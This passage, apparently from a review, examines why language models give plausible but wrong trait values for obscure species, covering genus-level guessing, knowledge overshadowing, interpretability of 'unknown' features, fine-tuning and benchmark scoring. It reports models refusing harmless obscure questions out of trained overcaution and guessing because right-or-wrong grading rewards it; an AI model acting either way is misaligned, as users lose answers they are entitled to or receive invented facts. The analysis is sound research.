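| Counting phrases in Wikipedia | 25% |
| Counting phrases in digitised books | 44% |
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 40% |
| RoBERTa (335 million) | 43% |
| GPT-3 (about 175 billion), after five examples | 82% |
| PaLM (540 billion), after five examples | 81% |

Without the examples, GPT-3 scored 71% and PaLM 53%. Even the high scores may understate the models' accuracy, because Liu and colleagues examined ten of PaLM's errors and found only one clear mistake, a red picnic basket. As the models grew, their answers agreed more with people's judgements, while their agreement with the phrase counts levelled off or fell. A large model may learn colours from longer passages, or learn that a sentence beginning "most bananas" is about ordinary bananas.

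GPT-3 and PaLM are now old, and today's leading models very probably do at least as well on bananas. Many also learn from pictures, and Paik and colleagues found that this reduced the bias but did not remove it.

The improvement may not extend to rare species. Paik and colleagues left out any object that appeared fewer than 25 times in Wikipedia, so they tested only objects with plenty of text about them. A model can learn the usual colour of bananas from thousands of passages on ripening, peeling and painting them, even if the most common phrase names a different colour. For an obscure beetle, the training text may include only one formal description and two field notes.

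The formal description of a species is an exception to reporting bias, since its author is supposed to record even obvious attributes. But people often write field notes because they saw something odd. One visitor, for example, reported white *L. laevigata* at a harbour in the Cook Islands. If a model's training text includes three such notes but not the description, the odd value may be the only one in that text.

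### Rare in the world, common in print

Rarity here means how little has been written about a concept, not how uncommon the species or disease is. There are few giant pandas but a great deal of writing about them, while a bacterium can be abundant in soil and have no article in PubMed. A test on rare diseases, discussed later, found no link between a disease's prevalence and the accuracy of models' answers.

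That result is consistent with everything above, because models learn from text, and a disease with a hundred known patients may have attracted more papers than one with a million. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found something similar for computer scientists. Every model recognised the lead developer of FlashAttention, a widely used piece of software, who had about 3,000 citations in the database used. Only 18% of the models recognised another researcher with 24,000. Software documentation, tutorials and blog posts repeat a developer's name in a way that citations don't.

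Shared names add to the problem because a mention of a name may refer to something else. English Wikipedia, for example, has articles on eight Colorado Rivers. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, models recognised researchers with common East Asian surnames about half as often as researchers with distinctive names, even after the author allowed for citations. Biologists give each species a unique scientific name, which helps, but many species share their common names with others.

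How rare a concept is also depends on the language. Braslavski and colleagues compared page views on the English and Chinese Wikipedias and found a correlation of 0.62 for rivers but only 0.16 for natural disasters. An earthquake that hardly appears in English may be well documented in Chinese, so how much a model learns about it depends on the mix of languages in the training text.

A curator deciding which of a model's values to check first would therefore do better to sort the species by how many publications describe them than by how rare they are in the wild. This count is only a rough guide, because many of those publications never mention the trait in question.

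## Why does a model give a plausible value instead of saying it does not know?

If a model's training data never mentioned a beetle's colour, the model still calculates a probability for every colour word, and one of them comes out highest. The probabilities reflect what the model has learned about the beetle's genus, the parts of its name and its better-known relatives, so the most probable colour usually sounds right. Whether the model gives that colour or says it does not know depends largely on how developers trained it after it learned to predict text.

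### Guessing from the genus

Suppose a genus has ten species, of which seven are brown, two green and one red. A model has learned how common each colour is in the genus but not which species is which colour. It will predict the training text best if it gives "brown" a probability of 70%, "green" 20% and "red" 10% for all ten species. Further training does little to change this, because the text rarely states the colour of any one species.

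A program that always prints the most probable colour answers "brown" every time and is right about seven species. Picking colours at random in proportion to their probabilities would be right only 54% of the time, since 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. The program's three errors are all on the green and red species, whose colour distinguishes them from the rest. The ten species make 45 pairs, 23 of which differ in colour. A table that lists every species as brown is therefore 70% accurate but misses all 23 differences. The next section covers similar genus-based errors in microbes.

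Names provide clues too. The Latin *rufipes* means "red-footed", so a model can make a good guess at the leg color of a beetle with that name even if it has read nothing else about it. The English name "blue sea star" suggests a color just as strongly, but most *Linckia laevigata* off Thailand are not blue.

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested how models respond when they have only a name to go on. Jung and Gonen made up more than 60,000 terms and titles, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Octave of Florian", by recombining parts of real ones, and kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens. Models often described these things as if they existed. Even in some of the answers that Jung and Gonen counted as declining, the model split the name into its parts and guessed a meaning from them.

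A model that does not know a number can still guess one from a plausible range. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* points out that founding years mostly lie between 1500 and 2025. A model that knows only this range can invent a year that looks reasonable, but the year will almost always be wrong.

Different models can make the same guess. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* uses this to test whether models are related, since two models that often give the same wrong answers about obscure facts probably share weights or a training history. A curator who gets "brown" from two models in the same family therefore has little more evidence than one model's answer would provide.

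### When a common fact displaces a rare one

In the genus example, the model never learned the colours of individual species. A model can also get a fact wrong even though its training text stated it, because a more common fact displaces it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this knowledge overshadowing in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. When they asked a Qwen model for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, it named Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian, because the words "machine learning" had outweighed "African". DeepSeek-V3 attributed a paper on scaling laws to Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on the subject, much as GPT-4 attributed *Choke* to the better-known author.

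To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on made-up statements. Each common statement had a rarer counterpart that shared most of its words but had a different ending. The researchers gave the trained models the beginning of a rare statement and counted how often they added the common ending. They divided this by how often the models completed the common statements correctly, to get a relative hallucination rate *R*. It followed a simple formula:

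*R* = *α* log(*P*/*P*₀)

*P* is the number of common statements for each rare one, and *α* and *P*₀ are constants fitted to the data. Going from 2:1 to 4:1 therefore raises *R* as much as going from 50:1 to 100:1. Zhang and colleagues found that the formula held for ratios up to 100:1, but it must fail at some higher ratio because *R* would otherwise exceed its maximum. Similar formulas described how *R* changes with the size of the model and with the relative length of the prompt, which is its full length divided by the length of the part that distinguishes the rare statement. The formulas predicted hallucination rates in models fine-tuned on other tasks with an average error of 8%.

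The formula for relative length may explain why species are easy to confuse. A question about a beetle's leg colour may have 15 tokens, and only the three in the second half of its scientific name distinguish the beetle from a well-described species in the same genus. The relative length is then 15/3 = 5, and it would be higher if the question were longer.

Larger models showed more overshadowing, and an earlier study, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), found the same. This and the evidence that larger models know more obscure facts can both be true, because *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* counts all the facts a model gets right, while Zhang and colleagues looked only at rare statements that resemble a more common one. A larger model could answer more questions about obscure beetles overall and still mix up two similar ones more often.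 The made-up statements also consisted of randomly chosen tokens, so they lacked the context that might help a large model distinguish real species.

Overshadowed facts can sometimes be recovered. Zhang and colleagues hid parts of a question one at a time to find the words that had little effect on the answer, then favoured answers that became more probable when those words were present. This raised a Llama 2 model's accuracy on one set of questions from 41% to 65%. The method can't help with a species whose colour the model never learned.

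### Familiar names switch off "I don't know"

Training a model only to predict text does little to teach it to decline. Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, working as a plain text predictor, the beginning of a sentence about the sport played by Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model, and it continued with "pickleball". When they asked the same question with the model working as a chat assistant, it apologised and replied that it could find no record of such a sports figure. The difference comes from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, often of how an assistant should answer.

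Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024) found part of the mechanism in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They called an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, to look for features that were active for one group and not the other. Some features separated the two groups across all four types of entity. One "unknown" feature responded to the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" and to a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

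Changing these features changed the answers. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smaller Gemma model, it declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. When they removed the feature's influence from the weights, the model declined far less often. Strengthening the "known" feature could make it invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The "unknown" feature works partly by reducing the attention from later parts of the model to the name, which they normally use to retrieve the entity's attributes.

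Anthropic found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for declining are active by default in a chat, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model can therefore give a wrong answer when it recognises a name but doesn't know the attribute. When researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he did not write. Some of the familiar-name features were active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked for a paper by a less famous researcher.

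These experiments only partly explain why a model gives a plausible value instead of saying it does not know. Anthropic had to change the features by much more than they normally vary, and strengthening the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline a question about Michael Jordan. Ferrando and colleagues also used large changes and found weaker effects in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

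Even so, a check on the name rather than the attribute would help explain the errors about founding years described in the previous section, since the name of a famous bridge could suppress "I don't know" even when the model doesn't know the year it opened. The same could happen with a well-known bacterium and a property that hardly anyone has measured. For a truly obscure species, the name itself should be a warning, although a familiar genus name might weaken it. (None of these experiments used species.)

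Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature related to uncertainty. Given one correct and one incorrect answer from a small Gemma model, it distinguished them correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So the model can give an answer even when it has some internal sign that the answer is likely to be wrong.

### The question can presume too much

Someone who asks when a term originated takes for granted that the term exists. Jung and Gonen compared questions of this kind with direct questions about whether their made-up concepts existed. The table gives the share of answers that did not decline or question the premise, for a sample of made-up medical, scientific and legal terms:

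| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 2% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |

GPT-OSS rarely said that a made-up term existed when asked directly, yet it supplied a place for nearly three quarters of them. The columns for meaning probably overstate how often models invent facts. A doctor could explain "levamisole dermatitis" without inventing anything, since levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflamed skin. Dates and places are better evidence because nobody could work them out from the words. The models differ enormously on dates and places, so a model doesn't have to invent values.

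Training on specialist text didn't reliably make models less likely to answer questions about made-up medical terms. Averaged over the four kinds of question, MedGemma, a medical version of a small Gemma 3 model, answered 47%, compared with 90% for the general version. But BioMistral, a biomedical version of Mistral, answered 76%, compared with 67% for the model it was built on.

Made-up concepts are useful for studying rare ones because any date or place a model gives for them must be invented. Jung and Gonen also tested real concepts that appeared no more than 15 times in the same collection of text. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of concept, the rate at which models declined to answer about made-up concepts had a correlation of 0.76 with the rate for rare concepts, and 0.32 with the rate for common ones. A model that readily gives values for made-up concepts will probably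 do the same for rare real ones, although those answers may happen to be correct.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

Fine-tuning can teach a model to decline to answer, but researchers have long suspected that it can also teach a model to make up answers. If the training examples contain facts the model hasn't learned, fine-tuning rewards it for stating things it has no basis for.

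Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with Google's PaLM 2-S model. They sampled 170 answers to each question and called a fact unknown if none was right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets with different proportions of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

In Gekhman and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. The unknown facts reduced its accuracy only a little until it had learned them, and much more afterwards. In the run that used only unknown facts, accuracy on questions that the original model had reliably answered fell from 96% at the best stopping point to 56% after long training. Accuracy also fell on types of question that weren't in the fine-tuning set. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned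 a habit of answering without knowledge.

A later experiment points to a different cause. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same kind of damage in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, with accuracy on well-known facts falling by about 15 percentage points. They then fine-tuned models on invented facts about invented places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb42". The realistic names caused more forgetting as their number grew, while the identifiers caused almost none, even with a million new facts. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, for example, the model made errors about real cities such as Milan. If the model were learning a habit of answering, both kinds of name should have done similar damage, and if it were running out of storage, a large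 enough number of either kind should have done damage.

Kaplan and colleagues therefore attribute most of the damage to interference between names with similar internal representations. But they measured errors only on questions the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning. A model could also become more willing to invent answers to questions it never knew how to answer, and this measure would miss that.

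Interference would be a particular problem when fine-tuning a model on a trait database, because species in the same genus share half their scientific name. Training the model on 500 new species might make its answers about their relatives less accurate. This is an extrapolation from results on invented places, but it would be easy to test by comparing the model's answers about the relatives before and after fine-tuning.

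Changes to training can limit the damage. Kaplan and colleagues kept a copy of the model from early in fine-tuning and penalised the new version for departing from the copy's predictions. This reduced the loss from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a small number of known facts late in training also helps. Gekhman and colleagues tried replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know", and their results help explain why developers might not want to do that.

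### Right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" whenever *p* is above zero. For example, picking one of the eleven basic colours at random would earn about 0.09 points per question.

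Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold *t*, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so the best policy is to answer above the threshold and decline below it. For the genus that is 70% brown, the scores for answering "brown" are:

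| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Expected score for "brown" | Best policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 | answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.2 | decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.0 | decline |

(Kalai and colleagues give the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, when half the fine-tuning examples were unknown facts, the ordinary model answered every test question and got 43% right and 57% wrong. The model trained to give "I don't know" for the unknown facts answered 59% of the questions and got 62% of those right, or about 36 correct answers and 22 wrong ones per 100 questions. Which model scores higher therefore depends on how heavily the scoring penalizes wrong answers.

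Under right-or-wrong grading, the ordinary model scores 43 and the model that can decline scores 36, although the ordinary model makes more than twice as many errors. If each error loses 1 point, the ordinary model scores −14 and the model that can decline scores +14. If each error loses 3 points, both scores are negative, so even the more cautious model answers too often for someone who needs to be 75% sure.

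Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. They argue that separate hallucination tests can't offset this if the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. Giving the model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive, because a guess still scores better than declining when the search finds nothing.

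Human preferences may also lead models to guess. Developers often fine-tune models to produce answers that people rate highly, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters tend to prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

The calculation shows which policy earns the most points, but not how much benchmark scores influence developers. Google and Meta both trained models to decline some questions even though common benchmarks gave no credit for declining. The base model would produce falsehoods however answers were graded, for the reasons given in the previous section, so scoring can at most explain why later training doesn't remove them.

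Changing the instructions alone may not be enough. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for one author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A confidence threshold also works only if the model's confidence is accurate. If a model is 90% confident of "brown" but right only 70% of the time, it will answer at a threshold of 0.75 and lose an average of 0.2 points per question.

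### What it costs to decline

Teaching a model to decline can also suppress correct answers, as the fall from 43 to 36 shows. Badhe and colleagues describe models that decline obscure but harmless questions because training has made them too cautious. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, such refusals can hide tens of percentage points of accuracy on facts the model could have supplied.

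Meta has documented training Llama 3.1 to decline questions it can't answer. In Jung and Gonen's 2026 results, the 8-billion-parameter version answered only 7% of questions about made-up concepts, the lowest rate of the six models tested on the full set, but it was also among the models that most often declined questions about common, real concepts. The 70-billion-parameter version in the Llama 3 family explained 51% of a sample of made-up terms, compared with 26% for the 8-billion-parameter version, so the same general approach to training doesn't guarantee that models will decline equally often. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of training a model to decline, because the models differ in other ways.

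When a model declines to answer, its response can still contain false statements. Jung and Gonen checked 64 such responses by hand and found that 23 made specific claims about related concepts, and that 11 of those 23 included something false or non-existent. For example, a model might decline to describe an obscure beetle and then invent a fact about its genus.

Penalties for errors also don't change the model's best guess. With a threshold of 0.5, the best policy for the ten-species genus is still to call every species brown, which gets the three unusual ones wrong. With a threshold of 0.75, the model avoids those three errors but also withholds seven correct colours. It can't do better without information about the individual species.

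The model could, however, answer that most species in the genus are brown and that it doesn't know the colour of this one. Kalai and colleagues mention hedging and leaving out details as alternatives to "I don't know", and a statement about the genus keeps the useful part of the guess without presenting it as a fact about the species. That answer would get no points on a test where the correct answer is "green", and a trait database with a single column for colour would have no place to record it. Adding a column for whether each value describes the species or only its genus would solve the database's problem.

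## How often are the values wrong?

Published error rates for what models state about species range from about 4% to 73%. Much of this spread comes from differences in what researchers asked and how they scored the answers. The three largest studies cover microbes, species on the Red List of threatened species, and a broad mix of animals, plants and fungi. Nearly all the models in them date from 2025 or earlier, and the leading models have since improved a lot on general tests of obscure facts.

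### Two hundred microbes that don't exist

In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would claim to know species that don't exist. They invented 200 names, 50 of each kind: pairs of English words ("Amber Field"), made-up Latin-looking names ("*Solispira lumina*"), real genera with an invented second word ("*Mycobacterium ferrum*") and invented genera with a real second word ("*Temporibacter coli*"). For each name, a model had to rate its knowledge of the species as limited, moderate or extensive, or answer "NA" if it didn't recognise the species.

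Across 57 models released between 2023 and 2025, 33.6% of responses claimed some knowledge. GPT-5 nano claimed knowledge of 0.5% of the names, GPT-5 of 2.5%, and Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, of 92%. The average weights all models equally, including small ones from 2023, so users of a leading 2025 model would have seen far fewer false claims than 33.6% suggests.

The rate also measures claims of knowledge rather than invented values, because nobody asked the models for values. Some of the claims were mild. The prompt described a "limited" species as one with, among other things, fewer than ten scientific articles and no complete genome sequence, and a model could easily apply that description to a name it had never seen. The project's web page, Münch and colleagues' *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, also gives a rate that counts only claims of moderate or extensive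 knowledge, which is 0–0.5% for the leading models and about 65% for the weakest.

The wording of the prompt mattered, at least for weaker models. Llama 3 8B claimed to know 98% of the names when the prompt offered no "NA" option and 97.5% when it did. The figure fell to 74% only when the prompt also defined each level of knowledge.

A low rate can reflect general caution as well as an ability to tell real names from fake ones. When Münch and colleagues asked the same question about real species, GPT-5 nano answered "NA" about twice as often as most other models. Its near-perfect score on invented names may therefore be partly due to a general tendency to answer "NA" when a name is obscure.

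### Ten traits of real microbes

Unlike the first experiment, the second asked for values. Münch and colleagues gave 31 models only the names of 3,876 real species, without web search, and asked for ten traits of each. They then compared the answers with a database of microbial traits. The models had to choose from a fixed list of values for each trait. The lists didn't include "I don't know", so a model had to guess whenever it didn't know the answer.

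The scores are balanced accuracies, which average the share of correct answers within each category. Suppose that 10 species out of 100 form spores and 90 don't. A model that answers "no" every time has an ordinary accuracy of 90%, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the average of 0% for the spore-formers and 100% for the others. A second model that is right about 8 of the 10 spore-formers and 72 of the 90 others gets 80% on both measures. Ordinary accuracy would rank the first model higher, although it gives the same answer for every species. The Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research's *Evaluating LLM performance on fundamental microbial phenotype prediction* gives this as the reason for using the balanced measure.

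Averaged over all the models, balanced accuracy was 89.8% for spore formation (whether a microbe can turn into a dormant, hardy form) and 53.0% for biofilm formation (whether it grows in slimy layers on surfaces). Guessing would score 50% on a yes-or-no trait, so the models' answers about biofilms were barely better than chance. The most likely reason for the gap is that related species tend to share the ability to form spores, so a model can infer the answer from the microbe's group. Biofilm formation is harder to infer this way because it can vary between strains of one species and with growth conditions. The reference values for biofilms may also be less reliable, since a "no" might mean only that nobody saw a biofilm in a single experiment.

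The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 77% on average across the traits. Larger models did better, with a correlation of 0.74 between accuracy and the logarithm of parameter count, although only 15 models had a published size. The best models of 2024 and 2025 scored about 10 points higher than mid-sized ones from 2023.

Balanced accuracy gives rare categories as much weight as common ones, so a score of 77% does not mean that 23% of the values are wrong. Some of the categories here contain very few species. Gram staining, for instance, is a dye test that sorts most bacteria into positive and negative, but a few species are variable. A model that labelled every positive and negative species correctly but missed every variable one would score 67%, although very few of its values would be wrong. Gram staining had the second-lowest average of the traits, which Münch and colleagues attribute to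 the variable species. Only eight species in the data need biosafety level 3, the strictest of the three laboratory containment levels in the test, so a mistake about one of them takes about 4 points off a model's score for that trait.

However, the scores describe the better-documented microbes. Münch and colleagues chose the 3,876 species because their database entries were fairly complete, and left another 15,256 with sparser records out of the main comparison. Species with fewer Google results had more gaps in their entries. Accuracy is probably lower for the omitted species, but it is hard to say by how much because there are fewer records to check against.

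Models' ratings of their own knowledge give some indication of how accurate their values are. Balanced accuracy averaged 72.6% for species on which a model rated its knowledge "limited", 76.2% for "moderate" and 79.7% for "extensive", a range of only seven points. Models did far better than chance on species rated "limited", presumably because they could draw on information about related species, and still made many mistakes on those rated "extensive". They also used the labels very differently. GPT-4 rated its knowledge as extensive for 111 species and GPT-4o mini for 1,391. The next section considers whether such ratings can serve as a filter.

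### Errors shared by a whole genus

Some errors directly show group-level guessing. *Streptomyces* bacteria grow as branching filaments, which the trait database files under the odd label "tail". Most models called them rods, the shape of many other bacteria. GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, chose "tail", and largely for that reason it had the best cell shape score of all 31 models, 91.7%.

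That result suggests that the thousands of species in the test may amount to a few hundred independent facts. The order to which *Streptomyces* belongs has 329 species in the data, more than 8% of the total. A model that has learned one thing about the genus, or happens to read the label as the database's compilers did, gets most of those species right at once.

Errors about *Brucella* are more worrying because they concern safety. Several *Brucella* species cause serious disease and need level 3 containment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score for biosafety levels, 91%, and correctly identified all eight level 3 species. But it also assigned level 3 to *Brucella cytisi* and *Brucella grignonensis*, which need only level 1. Taxonomists had recently moved *B. cytisi* into *Brucella* from *Ochrobactrum*, and Münch and colleagues think the model overestimated its risk because of the other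 species in its new genus. The organism itself had not changed. This error was on the safe side, but the same mistake with a dangerous species in a mostly harmless genus would underestimate the risk, which would matter much more to a laboratory.

Münch and colleagues also used an AI agent with web search to check a sample of 45 values for which the database had no entry against the literature. Among the values for species where a model reported extensive knowledge, 26 gave a clear result, and the literature supported 21 of them (81%). With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 91%. Most of the contradicted values were cell shapes, where the model had given the usual shape for the genus. At that rate, adding all such values to the database would introduce about one false value for every four true ones.

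### The conservation status of 21,955 species

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) Red List assigns each species a category of extinction risk, such as Least Concern, Vulnerable or Critically Endangered, or lists it as Data Deficient. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information*, Uryu (2025) asked five models, without web search, about 21,955 species that the IUCN assessed in 2022 and 2023. Nearly half were vertebrates and most of the rest were plants.

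The models scored 94.9% on taxonomy and 27.2% on conservation status. The taxonomy questions were multiple choice and asked for groups no narrower than the family. The models scored 98.0% when the wrong options were random and 91.8% when those options were close relatives of the right answer. A species' genus is part of its name, and the genus determines the family, so a model could answer these questions without having read anything about the species.

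The five models averaged 27.2% accuracy on conservation status, below the 32.2% they would have scored by always naming the most common category. Uryu lists this baseline but states that the models beat it. GPT-4.1 did, with 42.8%, but the other four averaged about 23%. The models' answers did contain some information, since they were usually only about one step away from the right category, and many of the errors were swaps between Endangered and Vulnerable.

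Uryu attributes the difference between the two scores to a gap between knowledge and reasoning: models can retrieve facts but can't apply the numerical thresholds that define the categories, probably because of their architecture. The experiment doesn't support a claim this strong, because the models received only a species' name and no population or range data to apply the thresholds to. They had to remember what the IUCN had decided, as an expert given only the name would. A low score may just mean that few texts state an obscure plant's status, and that older texts may give a status that has since changed. Uryu also left out models built for extended reasoning. A fairer test of reasoning would supply the population figures and ask for the category.

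The results by group roughly fit the explanation that models make more errors on things that are rarely written about. The models gave the right status for 50.8% of mammals, 36.4% of birds, 33.5% of amphibians and 19.3% of plants. However, the test included only 193 mammals, and the most common status probably differs between groups, which alone would make some groups easier to guess.

Uryu also asked which countries each species lives in and what threatens it, but those results are hard to use because the figures conflict. The models chose threats from a list of 12, and 90.3% of responses reportedly included at least one correct threat. Each of those responses must have a precision (the share of listed threats that are correct) of at least 1/12, even if it listed all 12 threats. Average precision must therefore be at least 0.903/12, or 7.5%, but Uryu reports 4.2%. Either the 90.3% or the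 4.2% must be wrong, and the claim that models can't identify threats is based on the 4.2%.

### 196 questions about 35,856 species

The largest dataset has the highest estimated accuracy. *Cross-kingdom phenotype annotations for 35,856 species* (Moore, 2026) used xAI's Grok, with web search, to answer questions such as "Is this organism venomous?" about animals, plants and fungi. The possible answers were "definitely no", "probably no", "unknown", "probably yes" and "definitely yes". Moore then gave Claude Opus 4.7 the 196 answers for each of 200 randomly sampled species, and it estimated that 95–97% of these 39,200 answers were correct.

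Claude reached this figure in two ways. It first wrote rules for about 50 questions that can be answered from an organism's broad group. Under these rules, for instance, all land plants produce cellulose and no animals do. Grok's answers matched the rules in 96.5% of the 7,641 cases the rules covered. Claude then picked 20 species and checked 12 answers for each, relying on its own knowledge where it was confident and looking up the rest. It found about 237 of the 240 answers correct.

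The first method can't detect the errors that matter most here. Its answer key contains only group-level values, and Claude deliberately wrote no rules for traits that vary within a group. A model could get full marks using only each organism's broad group, such as bird, fungus or flowering plant. The 96.5% score therefore shows that Grok rarely makes elementary mistakes, though it made a few, such as denying that a cycad's cells have walls. The score is little evidence of whether Grok gives correct values for traits that differ between beetles.

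The second method does cover traits specific to a species, but it is very small and, according to the audit, leaned towards familiar organisms. One of the three or so errors was coding the black carpenter ant of eastern North America as primarily tropical. Both methods are also weakened because Claude and Grok learned from much the same web and may share mistakes. Claude's rules needed correcting too. Claude had classified a bryozoan, a small colonial sea animal, as a mite, and it dropped some rules after deciding that Grok's answers were defensible.

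One of the biases can be estimated from the audit's own figures. Grok was right 97.1% of the time when it answered "definitely" and 73.4% when it answered "probably". The "probably" answers make up 13.2% of the whole sample but less than 3% of the answers that the rules covered. Weighting the two rates by their shares of the whole sample gives:

0.868 × 97.1% + 0.132 × 73.4% ≈ 94.0%

That is below Claude's range, even assuming that Grok is as accurate on species-specific traits as on traits of whole groups.

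The sample contained no "unknown" answers, but Grok may have given some. Moore explains that the table was the completed version, after missing values had been handled, so Moore may have filled in those cells. Claude's conclusion from the sample that Grok always gives a value may therefore be wrong. Either way, a biologist who opens the audited table can't tell which values nobody knows.

### Why the percentages can't be ranked

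These studies only partly support the conclusion that models give accurate values for cellulose, fairly accurate values for microbes and inaccurate values for conservation status. Their designs also can't show that searching the web raises accuracy from 77% to 96%.

| Test | Answers compared with | Web search | Score | Score for always giving one answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Münch and colleagues, spore formation | trait database | no | 89.8% (balanced) | 50% |
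| Münch and colleagues, biofilm formation | trait database | no | 53.0% (balanced) | 50% |
| Uryu, conservation status | Red List | no | 27.2% | 32.2% |
| Moore, answers covered by rules | group-level rules by another model | yes | 96.5% | perhaps two thirds |

The scores mean little without the last column. About 67.5% of the answers in Moore's sample were "no", as one would expect when the same 196 questions cover both fungi and mammals, including questions about claws and chitin. If those answers are mostly right, a program that always printed "no" would score about two thirds on the sample as a whole. Converting Moore's results to balanced accuracy, or Münch and colleagues' to ordinary accuracy, could change the order of the studies, since the worked example above shows that two models can swap places when only the measure changes.

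The reference data vary in quality as well as type. The Red List is the official source for conservation status, so any answer that differs from the current list is wrong by definition. A microbial trait database compiles results from many experiments, and a model's answer might be right even when it disagrees with the database. Claude's rules are wrong for some organisms.

Grok had access to web search in Moore's dataset, but it also faced different questions, about different species, with a more lenient answer key. These differences make it impossible to isolate the effect of search. Giving a model the relevant text does seem to help with this kind of work. In *Human-in-the-loop large language models can accelerate biodiversity data mobilisation and synthesis*, OpenAI's Codex extracted data on Philippine land vertebrates from documents with more than 90% accuracy, though accuracy was very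 low for some groups of animals. But there the model only had to find values in the text it was given. Putting Münch and colleagues' questions to one model twice, with search on and off, could measure the effect of search. Later sections describe experiments of that kind.

### What the strongest models of late 2026 know

The newest models in the first two studies were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all well behind today's leaders. Current models would probably score higher on the microbe and Red List tests. General tests of factual recall give some idea of how much models have improved.

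Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a benchmark of difficult factual questions in business, health, law, science, the humanities and software. A model may decline to answer. Its net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so declining neither raises nor lowers the score, and a score of 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. The benchmark also has a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined. A rate of 88% means that when the model didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time, not that 88% of all its answers were wrong.

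When the test came out in November 2025, even the leading models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Early in 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the best net score, 13, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. By spring, Artificial Analysis had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 33. GPT-5.5 got the most questions right but had a net score of only 20. In late 2026, the leaders are Gemini 4 Carbon at 54, Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46.

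The published figures are enough to work out how four of these models dealt with every 100 questions. GPT-5.5, for instance, got 57 right and had a net score of 20, so it must have got 37 wrong. (Rounding makes the last row add up to 101.)

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, early 2026 | 54 | 41 | 5 | 13 | 43% |
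| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 20 | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, late 2026 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, late 2026 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 7% |

The later Gemini model gave only 5 more right answers than the earlier one, but 36 fewer wrong ones. Nearly all of the improvement came from declining questions that the earlier model would have answered wrongly. Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the questions slightly in October 2026, removing those that had become too easy and correcting faulty ones, but this lowered scores by an average of 2 points, so it can't explain the gain. Developers can evidently train a model to withhold most of its wrong answers without losing many right ones, which was much less clear from the older experiments on fine-tuning.

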